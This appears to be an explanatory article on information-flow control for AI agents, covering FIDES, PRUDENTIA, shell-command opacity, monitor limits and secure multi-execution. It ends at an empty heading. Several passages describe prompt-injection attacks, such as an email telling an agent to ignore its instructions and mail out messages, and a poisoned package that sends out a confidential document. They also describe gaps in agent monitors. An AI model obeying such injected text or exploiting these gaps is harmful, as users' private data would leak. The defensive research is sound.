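# Information-flow guarantees for AI agents that write and run code

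## What does information-flow control promise, and how is it applied to AI agents?

Information-flow control (IFC) is a branch of computer security that deals with what happens to data after a program has read it. An IFC system labels each piece of data to record who may read it or whether its source is trusted. It carries the labels along as the program computes, and blocks any action that would break a rule about those labels. Ordinary access control only decides who may open a file. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, pointed out that it does nothing to stop a program that has read the contents from passing them on, through error or malice.

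The theory of information-flow control dates from the 1970s. Since about 2024, security researchers have applied it to AI agents, which read private and untrusted material in one session and then act on it. The guarantees depend on knowing beforehand what each of an agent's tools reads and changes. Many agents now also write and run programs, and nobody has that knowledge about a program an agent has just written.

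### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

An AI agent is a large language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how this usually works. The software sends the model a conversation history, which holds the developer's instructions, the user's task and everything that has happened since. The model produces either a final reply or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the history and sends the history back to the model. The planner is the component that keeps the history and decides on the next step.

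A tool is a function, such as "search the mailbox" or "send a message", that the model can request but never runs itself. The model outputs the function's name and arguments as text in an agreed format, and the surrounding code parses that text and determines whether to run the function. The mechanism is simple enough that Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, reports building a version in a few dozen lines of Python. Separating request from execution is useful for security because a developer can add a check between them that does not depend on the model's judgement.

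Prompt injection works because the model reads instructions and data as one string of text. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. One of the emails contains a line telling the agent to ignore its instructions and send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. The model may comply. Training and filters make this less likely but don't guarantee that it won't happen. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) cites a study in which attackers beat one combination of such defences every time, and twelve others with similar ease. Developers can also make the user approve every risky action, but Willison expected that to fail too, since people learn to click "OK" as fast as they can.

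Information-flow control (IFC) assumes that the injection may succeed. Costa and colleagues trust the user, the developer's instructions, the model and the tool descriptions. Their adversary can tamper with outside data that tools fetch, and can also observe the effects of some tool calls. The defence has to hold whatever the model does after reading the tampered data.

### Labels and the join

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gave labels their mathematical form. The model has a set of labels and a relation between them, now usually written A ⊑ B, which means that data labeled A may flow to a place labeled B. It also has an operation that combines the labels of two inputs into the label of anything computed from them.

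Denning argued that, for consistency, these parts must form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a least upper bound. If data may move from A to B and from B to C, banning a move from A to C is pointless, because a program can copy the data through B. If a program may store a + b in c, banning it from storing a there is also pointless, because it can set b to zero. The label of a combination must therefore be at least as strict as the label of each input. It should also be no stricter than necessary, because if a and b may each flow to c separately, a program can copy both there and combine them. The combination therefore gets the least strict label that is at least as strict as both inputs' labels, which is called their join and written ⊔.

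For confidentiality a label can simply be the set of people allowed to read the data. Fewer readers means a stricter label, so the join is set intersection. Take the example in Costa and colleagues, where users A, B and C may read one document and users B, C and D another. A text derived from both gets the label

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

User A would otherwise learn something about the document closed to A, and likewise D.

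Integrity labels can be as simple as T for trusted and U for untrusted, with T ⊑ U. Then T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U, so a trusted report with one paragraph pasted in from the web is untrusted as a whole. Systems usually track integrity and confidentiality together, as pairs of labels. If the first document above is trusted and the second is not, the derived text carries the label (T, {A, B, C}) ⊔ (U, {B, C, D}) = (U, {B, C}).

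Sabelfeld and Myers credit Biba with the observation that integrity mirrors confidentiality, with rules about where data came from instead of where it may go. The symmetry is imperfect because a program can corrupt good data by computing incorrectly, even without an attacker. An integrity label of this sort records the data's sources but does not guarantee that the content is correct.

### Noninterference, and how far taint tracking falls short of it

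Data can move through a program in two ways, and Denning named both. An *explicit flow* copies or computes with data, as in b := c. An *implicit flow* reveals data through which branch the program took. Denning's example is

if a = 0 then b := c.

Someone who later finds b unchanged can often conclude that a was not zero, so information has flowed from a to b even though no assignment ran.

The guarantee that covers both is noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) originally defined it for groups of users in *Security Policies and Security Models*. One group does not interfere with another if what the first group does, using certain commands, has no effect on what the second group can see. A single program is noninterfering if an unauthorised observer cannot tell apart two runs with the same public inputs and different secrets. For integrity, changing the untrusted inputs must never change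 a protected output. The definition covers implicit flows without listing them because it is stated only in terms of inputs and observations. Whether a program satisfies it depends on what the observer can measure, and Sabelfeld and Myers list running time and power consumption among the difficult cases.

Most practical tools settle for taint tracking, which follows marked data through copies and computations and usually ignores branches. In 2016 Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, in *Explicit Secrecy*, set out to define exactly what that buys. With h secret and l public, a taint tracker catches

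l := h + 1

and misses

if h then l := 1 else l := 0,

although the second program also discloses something about h. Put such a test in a loop over the bits of a password and the whole password gets out.

Explicit secrecy treats the path a program followed as a straight sequence of changes to memory, and requires that sequence to be noninterfering. The guarantee doesn't cover what an observer learns from the choice of path. A program can therefore satisfy either explicit secrecy or noninterference and violate the other. For example, a program that prints h when h is zero, and prints 0 otherwise, always prints 0. It leaks nothing, but a taint tracker will still flag it.

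Sabelfeld and Myers explain why a tracker that also follows branches works badly at run time. Suppose l starts at 0 and the program sets it to 1 only if the secret h is 1. When h is 0, no assignment happens, so no check runs, and the unchanged l reveals h. A monitor observes only one execution, but detecting the leak requires comparing it with an execution that did not take place. The monitor can avoid the leak by treating everything after the branch as secret, but then labels only ever rise and soon become too strict for the results to be useful, a problem known as label creep.

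Costa and colleagues accept the weaker property, explicit secrecy, for agents because they argue that full noninterference would come close to forbidding any publicly visible tool call after any call that might have read a secret. Under explicit secrecy, an adversary who sees the order of an agent's tool calls may still infer a little about secrets. That is probably acceptable when an agent picks from a short list of tools, but less so when it runs programs. Schoepe and colleagues warn that ignoring implicit flows is most dangerous with malicious code, whose author can choose which flows to exploit.

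### FIDES, step by step

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built these ideas into a planner named FIDES, published in May 2025. FIDES labels the structured data that tools return, and each part can carry its own label, so an email can have a trusted timestamp and an untrusted body. The readers of an email are its sender and recipients. Messages from the user and the developer normally start out trusted and public.

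When a tool runs, FIDES takes the join of the labels on the request, the arguments and all the stored data that the tool may read. It gives that label to the result and to everything the tool may write. A *transfer rule* is a statement, written in advance, of how a tool's output labels depend on its input labels. To write one, somebody must first list what the tool may read and write. If the list omits a file, the label is wrong, and later checks will use the wrong label.

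No such rule exists for the language model itself. Nobody can work out which sentences of a long history determined a given reply, so FIDES treats the model as a black box and assumes that everything it read influenced the reply. It gives the model's output the join of the labels on everything the model has read so far, called the *context label*. This is safe but restrictive, because after a single untrusted web page enters the history, every later request from the model counts as untrusted, however harmless the page was. Siddiqui and colleagues have proposed a less restrictive method, which finds the messages that influenced a reply and generates the reply again from those alone. FIDES leaves it out for simplicity.

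One approach is to keep untrusted text away from the planning model, an idea that Willison published in April 2023 as the dual-LLM pattern. A *privileged* model receives the user's instructions and can request tools. A *quarantined* model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them. To summarise an email, the privileged model requests the fetch, and the controller stores the message as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the output as $VAR2. Finally, the privileged model requests that the controller display $VAR2, without having read the email or its summary. Willison acknowledged that the pattern adds complexity and reduces convenience, and called the solution "pretty bad".

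FIDES hides tool results more selectively. Before a tool result enters the history, the planner compares the label on each part with the context label. It stores the parts that would raise the context label in variables, and the model sees the rest unchanged. The planning model can ask a quarantined model a question about a variable, and the answer goes into a new variable whose label joins the context label with the labels of everything the question used. The planning model can also read a variable directly, but this makes the context label stricter from then on. CaMeL, a related design in which the model writes a small program as its plan, does not let the plan depend on tool results in this way.

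Take the request to summarise the latest three emails and send the summary to the user's manager. A basic agent reads the emails, its context becomes untrusted, and its request to send the message is untrusted as well. With FIDES the sequence is:

1. Fetch three emails. Their untrusted parts go into variables, and the context stays trusted.
2. Ask the quarantined model for a summary. The result goes into another variable.
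3. Request a message to the manager, with that variable as the body.

The request and the recipient are trusted because they come only from the user's words, and only the body is untrusted. A hostile email can still spoil the summary, for example by getting the quarantined model to return nothing, but it cannot change the recipient or trigger a different tool.

For some tasks, such as "If one of these emails asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar", the planning model needs information from untrusted text before it can choose a step. FIDES can limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, and a policy may allow this one bit of untrusted influence even if it would block a free-form string.

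### The check before each call

Before any tool runs, a policy engine compares the labels on the request and its arguments with the rules for that tool. Ordinary code makes this comparison, so the outcome does not depend on how persuasive an injected instruction is. Costa and colleagues give two standard policies, which Kolluri and colleagues call *trusted action* and *permitted flow*.

The trusted action rule covers consequential tools, such as one that makes a payment. It permits a call only if the decision to make it came from a trusted context and the arguments that matter are also trusted. The permitted flow rule covers tools that send data out. It allows a call only if every recipient may read the data.

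Permitted flow alone does not prevent an injection. An attacker could still cause the agent to send a message, though only to people entitled to its contents. Trusted action has the opposite gap, because it lets the user send confidential data to anyone. A developer gets the strongest protection by requiring both for outgoing data. Kolluri and colleagues require only one of the two, and the email summary shows why that is attractive. Suppose three different people wrote to the user. Each email's reader set contains only the user and that email's sender, so the intersection of the three sets is the user alone. Permitted flow would block sending the summary to anyone else, including the manager the user named. Trusted action allows it because the instruction came from the user.

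Sending the summary to the manager is a *declassification*, a deliberate relaxing of a confidentiality label. The danger in allowing declassification is that an attacker may control it. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, call a declassification robust if attackers cannot affect what the system releases or whether it releases anything, a definition they credit to earlier work by Zdancewic and Myers. They illustrate it with a program that publishes a secret z if a switch x is on. An attacker could control whether the release happens by flipping x, or change what is released by getting a different secret copied into z.

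This property follows almost directly from the either-or rule. When permitted flow holds, the recipients are already entitled to the data, so nothing is declassified. When it fails, the call needs a trusted context, which means no untrusted text influenced the decision to send. If the model had read a web page first, the check would block the same message to the same outsider because both conditions would fail.

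Checking only "the arguments that matter" gives a weaker guarantee than the full definition of trusted action. Costa and colleagues' formal version requires every argument to be trusted, including the message body, and this guarantees both halves of robustness. Their example of a practical rule for sending messages checks the request and the recipient but lets the body depend on untrusted content. The attacker then cannot influence whether the summary is sent or to whom, but a hostile email could induce the quarantined model to copy a password from the next email into the summary. The harm would be limited because the password would go to the manager, not the attacker.

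### Results on benchmarks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks in four simulated environments: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack. The model was GPT-4o, and the attacker knew which tools the agent had. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. The best probabilistic defence the researchers tried let 20 through. With the checks on, no injections succeeded against either FIDES or the basic agent. The checks stop the attacks, and FIDES uses variables to recover some of the work that the checks would otherwise block.

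The zero means that no attack broke the policy. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks still succeeded against FIDES with checks on, and 20 against the basic agent. Costa and colleagues reviewed such cases by hand and discounted them. In some, the benchmark had scored a blocked call as a success. In others, the policy allowed the action, or the attack altered a text without changing any tool call, which a user might still mind. The labels also favoured FIDES, because the team marked as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks use, whereas a company labelling its own mailboxes has no list of the fields attackers will use.

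The cost shows up in the share of tasks each agent completed with nobody attacking:

| Tasks completed (%), GPT-4o | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

On average, FIDES's task completion rate was about 8 points higher than the basic agent's under the same checks, and 16 points higher with o1, a reasoning model that handled variables better. The exception was travel, where many tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context. The basic agent completed no fewer travel tasks under the checks, while FIDES completed fewer because GPT-4o handled variables poorly. A good part of the banking losses came from the policy working as intended, because those tasks have the agent read a file and carry out the instructions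 in it, which is hard to distinguish from a prompt injection.

Kolluri and colleagues, from the same group, argued in February 2026 that such tables are unfair to IFC because they compare an agent that gets no human help with an undefended one that, in practice, would have a person approving its risky steps. They therefore counted how many approvals each agent needed. With GPT-5, a basic agent that needs approval for every consequential call completed 35.1% of AgentDojo tasks without any approvals. FIDES, which needs approval only where a check fails, completed 57.1% without approvals and 78.9% with unlimited approvals. Their own planner, PRUDENTIA, keeps FIDES's enforcement and also tells the planning model what the labels and policies are, so that it can take them into account. PRUDENTIA completed 72.7% without approvals and 80.0% with unlimited approvals.

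PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data once, which raises its integrity label. This step is called *endorsement* and is the counterpart of declassification. For a to-do list of ten items that arrives by email, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. Security then depends on the user checking that email properly, which the benchmark assumes they do.

PRUDENTIA blocked every attack and needed no approvals on WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents that operate a web browser, though the tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post. The team had first sorted the twelve browser tools by hand, classing clicking and typing as consequential but not scrolling or hovering. They assumed that an attacker cannot manipulate what scrolling and hovering do on sites like Reddit and GitLab.

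## Why does running generated code undermine guarantees built for known tools?

Kolluri and colleagues could sort twelve browser tools by hand because each tool does much the same thing every time an agent uses it. A shell, the program that runs typed commands, is also a single tool with a single description, but what it does depends entirely on the command, which the agent writes during the task.

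### What a rule for "send email" has to state

FIDES's transfer rule for a tool f rests on two lists, which Costa and colleagues write as R(f), what the tool may read, and W(f), what it may change. With the label ℓ on the request and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ on the arguments, the output label is

ℓ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ ⊔ (the join of the labels on everything in R(f)).

For a tool that sends email, a developer can list what the tool reads and what it changes in a few minutes. It reads its arguments and any file specified in the request as an attachment. It changes the user's "sent" folder and the recipients' mailboxes. The policy check also requires identifying who will see the result, such as the recipients of an email or the members of a group chat.

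All of this is available before the tool runs. Kolluri and colleagues express a policy as an upper limit on the label of the request and a separate limit for each argument. This works because the arguments have fixed roles. The "to" field always holds recipients, and the "body" field always holds text.

### Why agents moved to code anyway

An agent restricted to tools like this would keep its guarantees but be slow and expensive for some ordinary tasks. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of checking whether 20 employees kept to their budgets. With ordinary tool calls, the model goes through 20 rounds of requests, and thousands of expense lines enter its context. With code, the model writes one script that does all the lookups and returns only the employees who overspent.

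*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) was an early test of having models act by writing Python instead of requesting tools in text or JSON. Models that wrote Python had success rates up to 20 percentage points higher and needed up to 30% fewer actions. Companies later applied the same approach to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools. In *Code Mode*, Varda and Pai describe how the network company Cloudflare turned MCP tools into a programming library that models could use in their code. Agents could then handle more tools, and more complicated ones. Varda and Pai guess that this is because models have seen an enormous amount of real code in training and only a few contrived tool calls.

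Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives two examples of how tool calls can waste tokens (the word fragments that models process and developers pay for). If an agent uses tool calls to copy the transcript of a two-hour meeting from one service to another, the text passes through the model twice, which can add 50,000 tokens. In the other example, loading only the tool definitions the agent needed cut 150,000 tokens to 2,000. The gain depends on the task. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, Anthropic measured about 38% fewer billed input tokens at the same accuracy. On customer-service tasks with only one or two sequential calls per turn, scores did not change and the cost rose by about 8%.

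Much of the saving comes from keeping data out of the model's context, which is a problem for IFC because the context label records only what enters the context. A script can read an entire confidential file without any of it entering the context, and the label will stay public.

With programmatic tool calling, execution pauses whenever the script calls one of the developer's tools, and the request goes to the developer's application, which can still check the tool's name and arguments. But the script may have computed those arguments from the results of earlier calls, and the request doesn't record which ones. If the script sends an email after ten earlier calls, a policy engine would have to label the body as if all ten results went into it.

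*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) illustrates the tradeoff between arbitrary code and fixed tools with an agent that compiles a bibliography. Every entry must come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. If the agent can write arbitrary code, it can search, sort and pick out the earliest paper, but it can also skip the approved library function and write an invented entry straight into the file. Restricting the agent to a single tool that fetches an entry and appends it rules out invented entries, but the model then has to inspect the entries one at a time to find the earliest.

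### Why no rule covers "run this command"

Suppose an agent has written a script called report.py, which reads a confidential file, customers.csv, and a public file, prices.csv, computes one total and tries to post it to a public site. The agent then asks the shell tool to run

`python report.py`

That string is the tool's only argument, and neither the files nor the site appears in it. A transfer rule for the shell tool would have to specify what every possible command reads and changes. A program with no transfer rule is *opaque*. It may be opaque because an agent has just generated it, it is compiled, or its behaviour depends on the state of the machine.

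A programmer could read this particular script and write a rule for it, but nobody has that job. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that traditional security policies govern a fixed piece of code, such as an Android app, whose developer chooses its permissions before anyone installs it. An agent's script has no such developer, and a busy agent may write a new one every minute. Even if someone read each script, the text would often not be enough to write a rule from.

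One difficulty is that a command's meaning depends on the files and variables present when it runs. Before running a command, a shell replaces variables with their values and patterns such as `*` with the names of matching files. If the variable `DIR` holds the name of a folder, the command `rm -r "$DIR"/*` deletes what is in that folder, but if `DIR` is empty, the command starts deleting from the top of the disk. Greenberg and Blatt (2019), in *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell*, mention a script for the games service Steam in which a misunderstanding of this substitution wiped users' hard drives.

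Commands also start other programs. For example, `make test` runs whatever the project's build file lists under "test", and those programs can start more. One call to a shell tool may therefore perform many file and network operations, as *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) points out.

Some of the code may not be on the machine yet. The command `curl URL | bash` downloads a script and passes it directly to a second shell, so a check made beforehand has no script to examine. Kim and colleagues describe an attack that works through a package installer. A user asks an agent to compare a confidential design document with related work, and one of the papers the agent finds contains an instruction to install a program called acme-compare. Installing the program overwrites protected files, and running it sends the design document to the attacker. The command that runs it, `acme-compare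 doc/design.md`, looks like a reasonable step in the task.

Finally, a script can remain after the session that produced it ends. Anthropic suggests that agents save working code as functions for later use. If an agent writes such a function after reading a hostile web page, the function may contain the attacker's code. A later session starts with a trusted context, so its request to run the saved file will look trusted.

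Stored data causes the same problem even when the command is easy to describe. In an example from *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026), an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a sensitive inventory over it, and then runs the same upload command again. The transfer rule for that command is easy to write, since the command reads one named file and sends it to one named site. But the rule gives the wrong answer the second time unless something has updated the file's label in between.

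### Modelling commands in advance

Researchers have made some progress toward a general description of the shell. Greenberg and Blatt's Smoosh is a formal definition of the standard shell language that also works as a shell. It followed the standard more closely than the seven existing shells they compared it with. Smoosh can also run a script on a simulated machine and show every step of the rewriting, which handles cases like `"$DIR"/*` if someone supplies the initial files and variables.

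The simulation follows a single path through the script, so it does not cover what would have happened if a test had come out differently. The bigger gap is that the simulated machine can handle commands built into the shell but is, in Greenberg and Blatt's words, "insufficient to run executables". When a script reaches `python report.py`, the definition of the shell language covers starting Python, connecting its input and output, and waiting for it to finish, but not what Python does while it runs.

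*PaSh* (Vasilakis, Kallas and colleagues, 2020) speeds up shell scripts by running parts of them in parallel, which is safe only if those parts do not interfere with each other through files or other shared state. Vasilakis and colleagues considered automatic analysis of the commands infeasible, because commands are black boxes written in many languages, so they wrote descriptions of them by hand. Describing 47 commands took 708 lines and three to four hours.

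That takes little effort, and a similar library for security would be worth having. It would have to account for options, which can change what a command does. For example, `cat` handles each line of a file separately, but `cat -n` numbers the lines and so has to keep count. The description of `xargs`, which runs another command on the items of a list, has to depend on that command.

PaSh's command descriptions would not be enough for IFC. Vasilakis and colleagues put 105 of the standard POSIX commands, or 70.4%, in a class for commands with side effects, and PaSh needs little information about these commands beyond their class. A security engineer could easily add the missing detail for `cp`, which reads the source file and writes the destination. No such description exists for `python`, `make` or `bash`, because their effects depend on the program they are given.

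Mistakes and gaps in command descriptions also do more harm in security. PaSh assumes that its descriptions are correct. Where it has no description, or cannot determine the value of a variable, it leaves that part of the script unchanged, and the user loses only some speed. But a command that a security policy wrongly treats as harmless can leak data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes such a case in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but exempted one that makes a network lookup of its own, so an injected instruction could use that lookup to send secrets out.

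Running the command and watching what it does would avoid the need for a description. But as Sistla and colleagues note, the command may already have changed files or sent data by the time a monitor reacts, unless something holds those effects back.

### The safe default for an opaque program

FIDES's formula still works for an opaque program if R(f) includes everything the program could read, including every file its account may open and every server it may contact. The program might simply copy any one of these items to its output, and nobody has ruled this out, so a safe output label must be at least as strict as the label on every item. The least strict label that meets this condition is the join of all these labels and the labels on the request and its arguments. Justifying a looser label requires knowledge about the program that no algorithm can supply for every program.

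The same reasoning applies to writes. Any file the program had permission to change may now contain the program's output or still contain the old contents, so the file's new label has to cover both.

This default is cruder than taint tracking, but it covers both explicit and implicit flows within the program. Any secret the program copied into its output or only branched on was in A, so its label is already in the join.

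The trouble is how little it takes to reach the strictest label. Say Ana's laptop holds a public price list, a customer file that Ana, Ben and Cho may read, a salary letter that only Ana and Dev may read, and a PDF from the web. The first three are trusted and the PDF is not. An opaque program that could open all four produces output with the label

(T, everyone) ⊔ (T, {Ana, Ben, Cho}) ⊔ (T, {Ana, Dev}) ⊔ (U, everyone) = (U, {Ana}).

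Even if the program only prints today's date, the date is labeled untrusted and readable only by Ana. If the program could have written to the price list, the list gets the same label, and Ana can no longer send it to a customer without declassifying it. Deleting the PDF would not help if the program had network access, because any server could have supplied untrusted text.

Kim and colleagues tested a version of this default as a baseline. It labels all shell output secret and untrusted, and requires approval before every command. With nobody to give approval, the agent completed 21.3% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of shell work. Their system observes which files a command opens, so it can usually assign a less strict label. When its monitor loses a record of a file access, it goes back to treating the command as if it may have read any file.

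If Ana's agent runs report.py under the safe default, the total gets the label (U, {Ana}), and the permitted flow rule blocks the post to the public site. A sandbox containing only the script and its two input files would make A much smaller and remove the salary letter from the calculation, but the label on customers.csv would still block the post. Blocking it is right if the total adds up what customers spent. If the script opened customers.csv but computed the total from the prices alone, the default blocks a harmless post.

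## Which policies can be enforced on a program nobody has analysed?

To let the harmless version of report.py post its total, a system would have to show that nothing from customers.csv affects the post. No analyser can do this for every program, and neither can a monitor that watches a single run. But a monitor can enforce a stricter rule without reading any code, and a system that runs the program twice can let many harmless posts through.

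### The limits of reading the code

No tool can correctly determine, for every script, whether the script's public output depends on a secret. Given any program P that needs no input and prints nothing, one can write a script that runs P and then posts the secret. This script leaks the secret exactly when P finishes, so a tool that could always detect leaks could also determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every P. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every question about what programs compute, except questions that have the same answer for all programs.

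Many scripts are still easy to judge. The theorem only means that an analyser that always answers will sometimes be wrong, and its designers can choose which kind of mistake it makes. An analyser that never passes a script that leaks has to reject some scripts that don't leak.

Ngo, Massacci and colleagues (2015) point out in *Runtime Enforcement of Security Policies on Black Box Reactive Programs* that a check which must accept or reject a program after a finite amount of work can enforce only decidable properties, even when that work includes test runs.

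### What a monitor of one run can enforce

A monitor runs alongside a program, checks each step before it happens, and stops the program if the step would break the policy, so it does not have to predict what the program will do. Firewalls and operating system kernels work this way, as do the guards that approve or block an agent's tool calls one at a time. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out which policies such a monitor can enforce.

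The answer follows from how little the monitor has to go on, which is the steps of one run up to the present. A policy therefore has to meet three conditions:

1. It permits or forbids each run on its own, because the monitor has no other runs for comparison.
2. If it forbids a partial run, it also forbids every continuation of that run. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a forbidden beginning pass in the hope that later steps will make up for it.
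3. If it forbids a run, it already forbids some finite beginning of that run. Otherwise the monitor would never have grounds to step in.

A policy that meets all three is a *safety property*. Informally, it rules out some "bad thing" that happens at a definite step and that no later step can undo.

Access control is a safety property because it forbids a specific bad event, an attempt at an operation without the right to perform it. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives two more examples for an agent that handles email and payments. One caps the total the agent may transfer to any recipient in a day, and the other forbids sending anything after the user revokes access. To enforce the cap, the gate in front of the tools only needs to keep a running total for each recipient and day. Ray proves that a gate that decides before each irreversible call can enforce exactly those safety properties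 for which it can distinguish permitted from forbidden histories using its memory. *VIGIL* (2026), a monitor for the skills that developers write for agents, applies rules of this kind to whole runs, for example by allowing an action only after a particular check.

"Every payment is eventually confirmed" is not a safety property, because no finite run can break the rule. A confirmation may still arrive, however long the run has gone without one. A system could enforce the rule if it could hold each payment back until the confirmation came. Ray's gate cannot do this because it must decide immediately, and a payment cannot be recalled once it has gone through.

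A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. The rule "No request waits longer than ten seconds" is violated at a definite moment, but stopping the program does not prevent the violation, because time keeps passing. Schneider notes that the rule becomes enforceable if it counts the program's steps instead of seconds. Basin, Jugé and colleagues later extended the theory to cover this limit in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by separating the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

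A monitor must also be able to recognise a violation when it happens. "Never email personal data to anyone outside the approved list" is formally a safety property, but deciding whether a text contains personal data requires a judge that makes mistakes. Ray shows that such a judge has a fixed tradeoff between harmless emails blocked and violations missed, and that no wrapper using the same information can improve on it. The tradeoff is also hard to measure, because the agent tries different calls once the monitor starts blocking some, so error rates from runs without the monitor may not carry over.

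### Why secrecy takes more than one run to judge

Suppose a run of report.py posts the figure 1,200. That run alone doesn't show whether a different customer file would have changed the figure. Noninterference therefore fails Schneider's first condition, and no monitor that observes only a single run can enforce it exactly.

Clarkson and Schneider developed a general theory of such policies in *Hyperproperties* (2009). An ordinary policy is a set of permitted runs, and a program complies if all its runs belong to the set. A *hyperproperty* is a set of permitted sets of runs, where each set is the complete behaviour of some program. They use response time as an example from outside secrecy. Requiring the mean response time in each run to be under a second is an ordinary policy, because each run can be checked separately. Requiring the mean over all runs to be under a second is a hyperproperty,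 because a slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast.

For deterministic programs, noninterference is a *2-safety* property, because two finite runs with the same public inputs but different public outputs are enough to prove a violation. A k-safety property is one whose violations can always be proved with at most k finite runs. Schneider's safety properties are the case k = 1.

When a monitor stops extra runs, it never breaks a safety property, but it can break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing freely among the three. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies a policy requiring the possible outputs to be independent of the secret. Removing every run except those that output the secret bit leaves a system that always reveals it.

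*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to agents with the example of a scheduling assistant. The assistant may tell colleagues when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. Suppose two weeks have the same free slots, but one busy slot is a confidential interview in the first week and an ordinary meeting in the second. The assistant offers Tuesday in the first week and Thursday in the second. Both slots are free, so neither run looks wrong by itself, and only comparing them shows that the offer depended on why the user was busy.

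Their proof that a monitor of single runs cannot catch this relies on the fact that any run has the same output as itself, so a system with only one possible run always satisfies the policy. A monitor that never raises a false alarm must therefore let every individual run pass, so it detects no violations. Nine language models approved almost every action when they screened a pair of runs like these one action at a time, but they flagged the problem when they could see both runs together. None of the six commercial and research guardrails that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs.

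Agents add a further difficulty because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so two runs may differ by chance without revealing anything. Pandey and colleagues prove that no single observation can distinguish a safe random agent from a leaky one, and that even comparing many runs gives a monitor only statistical evidence. For the scheduling assistant, a developer can avoid this problem by supplying a calendar that omits the reasons.

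### A stricter rule that works on any program

When a monitor cannot enforce noninterference exactly, it can enforce a safety property that implies it. Schneider's standard example forbids sending messages after reading a file. For report.py, a suitable version forbids network requests after the program reads a secret file.

The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "nothing secret read", where it allows network requests. When the program opens a secret file, the monitor moves to "secret read" and stays there. In that state, the monitor stops the program at any attempt to make a network request.

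This is enough to keep secrets from leaking over the network. Until a deterministic program reads its first secret, it behaves the same way whatever the secrets are, so it sends the same requests. After that, it sends none. Someone watching the network therefore sees the same traffic whatever customers.csv contains. The argument covers both explicit and implicit flows and requires no analysis of the code.

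The drawback is that the rule stops report.py whether or not the total depends on the customer file. The order of events also matters. The rule allows a script that posts the total from prices.csv and then opens customers.csv, but stops the same script if those two steps are swapped. Schneider accepted that a stricter policy may forbid harmless runs, and noted that the strictest policy forbids everything.

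The monitor works without any analysis of the program, but the rule holds only if the monitor recognises every way the machine can send a message. Schneider warned that there may be many, "some obvious and others buried deep". The program must also be unable to tamper with the monitor's record of its state. If report.py can save the total in an ordinary file, another program that has read no secret file can send it later. The record therefore has to follow the data from one program to the next, as floating labels do in some operating systems.

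### Running the program once for each label

*Secure multi-execution* takes a different approach, which is to produce the missing second run. Devriese and Piessens (2010), in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, proposed it for JavaScript in web browsers, where a page may load code that nobody has checked. The system starts one copy of the program for each label and intercepts every input and output:

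- A copy performs an output only if the output has the same label as the copy. Otherwise the system skips it.
- A copy performs an input itself if the input has the same label as the copy.
- If the input's label is less strict than the copy's, the copy waits for the copy at the input's label to read it and then reuses the value.
- If the input's label may not flow to the copy's label, the copy receives a fixed dummy value, such as an empty file.

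Suppose that prices.csv gives the price of an item as 10 and customers.csv records 120 items sold. Running report.py with the labels "public" and "confidential" then looks like this:

| Step in report.py | Public copy | Confidential copy |
|---|---|---|
| Read prices.csv | Reads the file | Reuses what the public copy read |
| Read customers.csv | Receives an empty file | Reads the file |
| Compute the total | 0 | 1,200 |
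| Post the total to the public site | Posts 0 | Skips the post |

The site receives a zero, which reveals nothing about the customers. Output for someone allowed to see the customer file, such as a line on Ana's screen, would come from the confidential copy and show 1,200. If the script had opened customers.csv but computed the total from the prices alone, both copies would get the same total, and the public copy would post the correct one. The safe default and the two-state monitor would both block that post.

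Devriese and Piessens proved two theorems for a small deterministic language. The first is that every program is noninterfering under multi-execution, because a copy that produces public output never receives a secret. The second is that if a program was already noninterfering and a normal run of it finishes, multi-execution does not change that run's inputs or outputs. Neither theorem conflicts with the earlier limits, because Rice's theorem concerns deciding whether a program leaks, which multi-execution does not need to decide, and Schneider's concerns monitors that observe only one run.

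### How far the method extends

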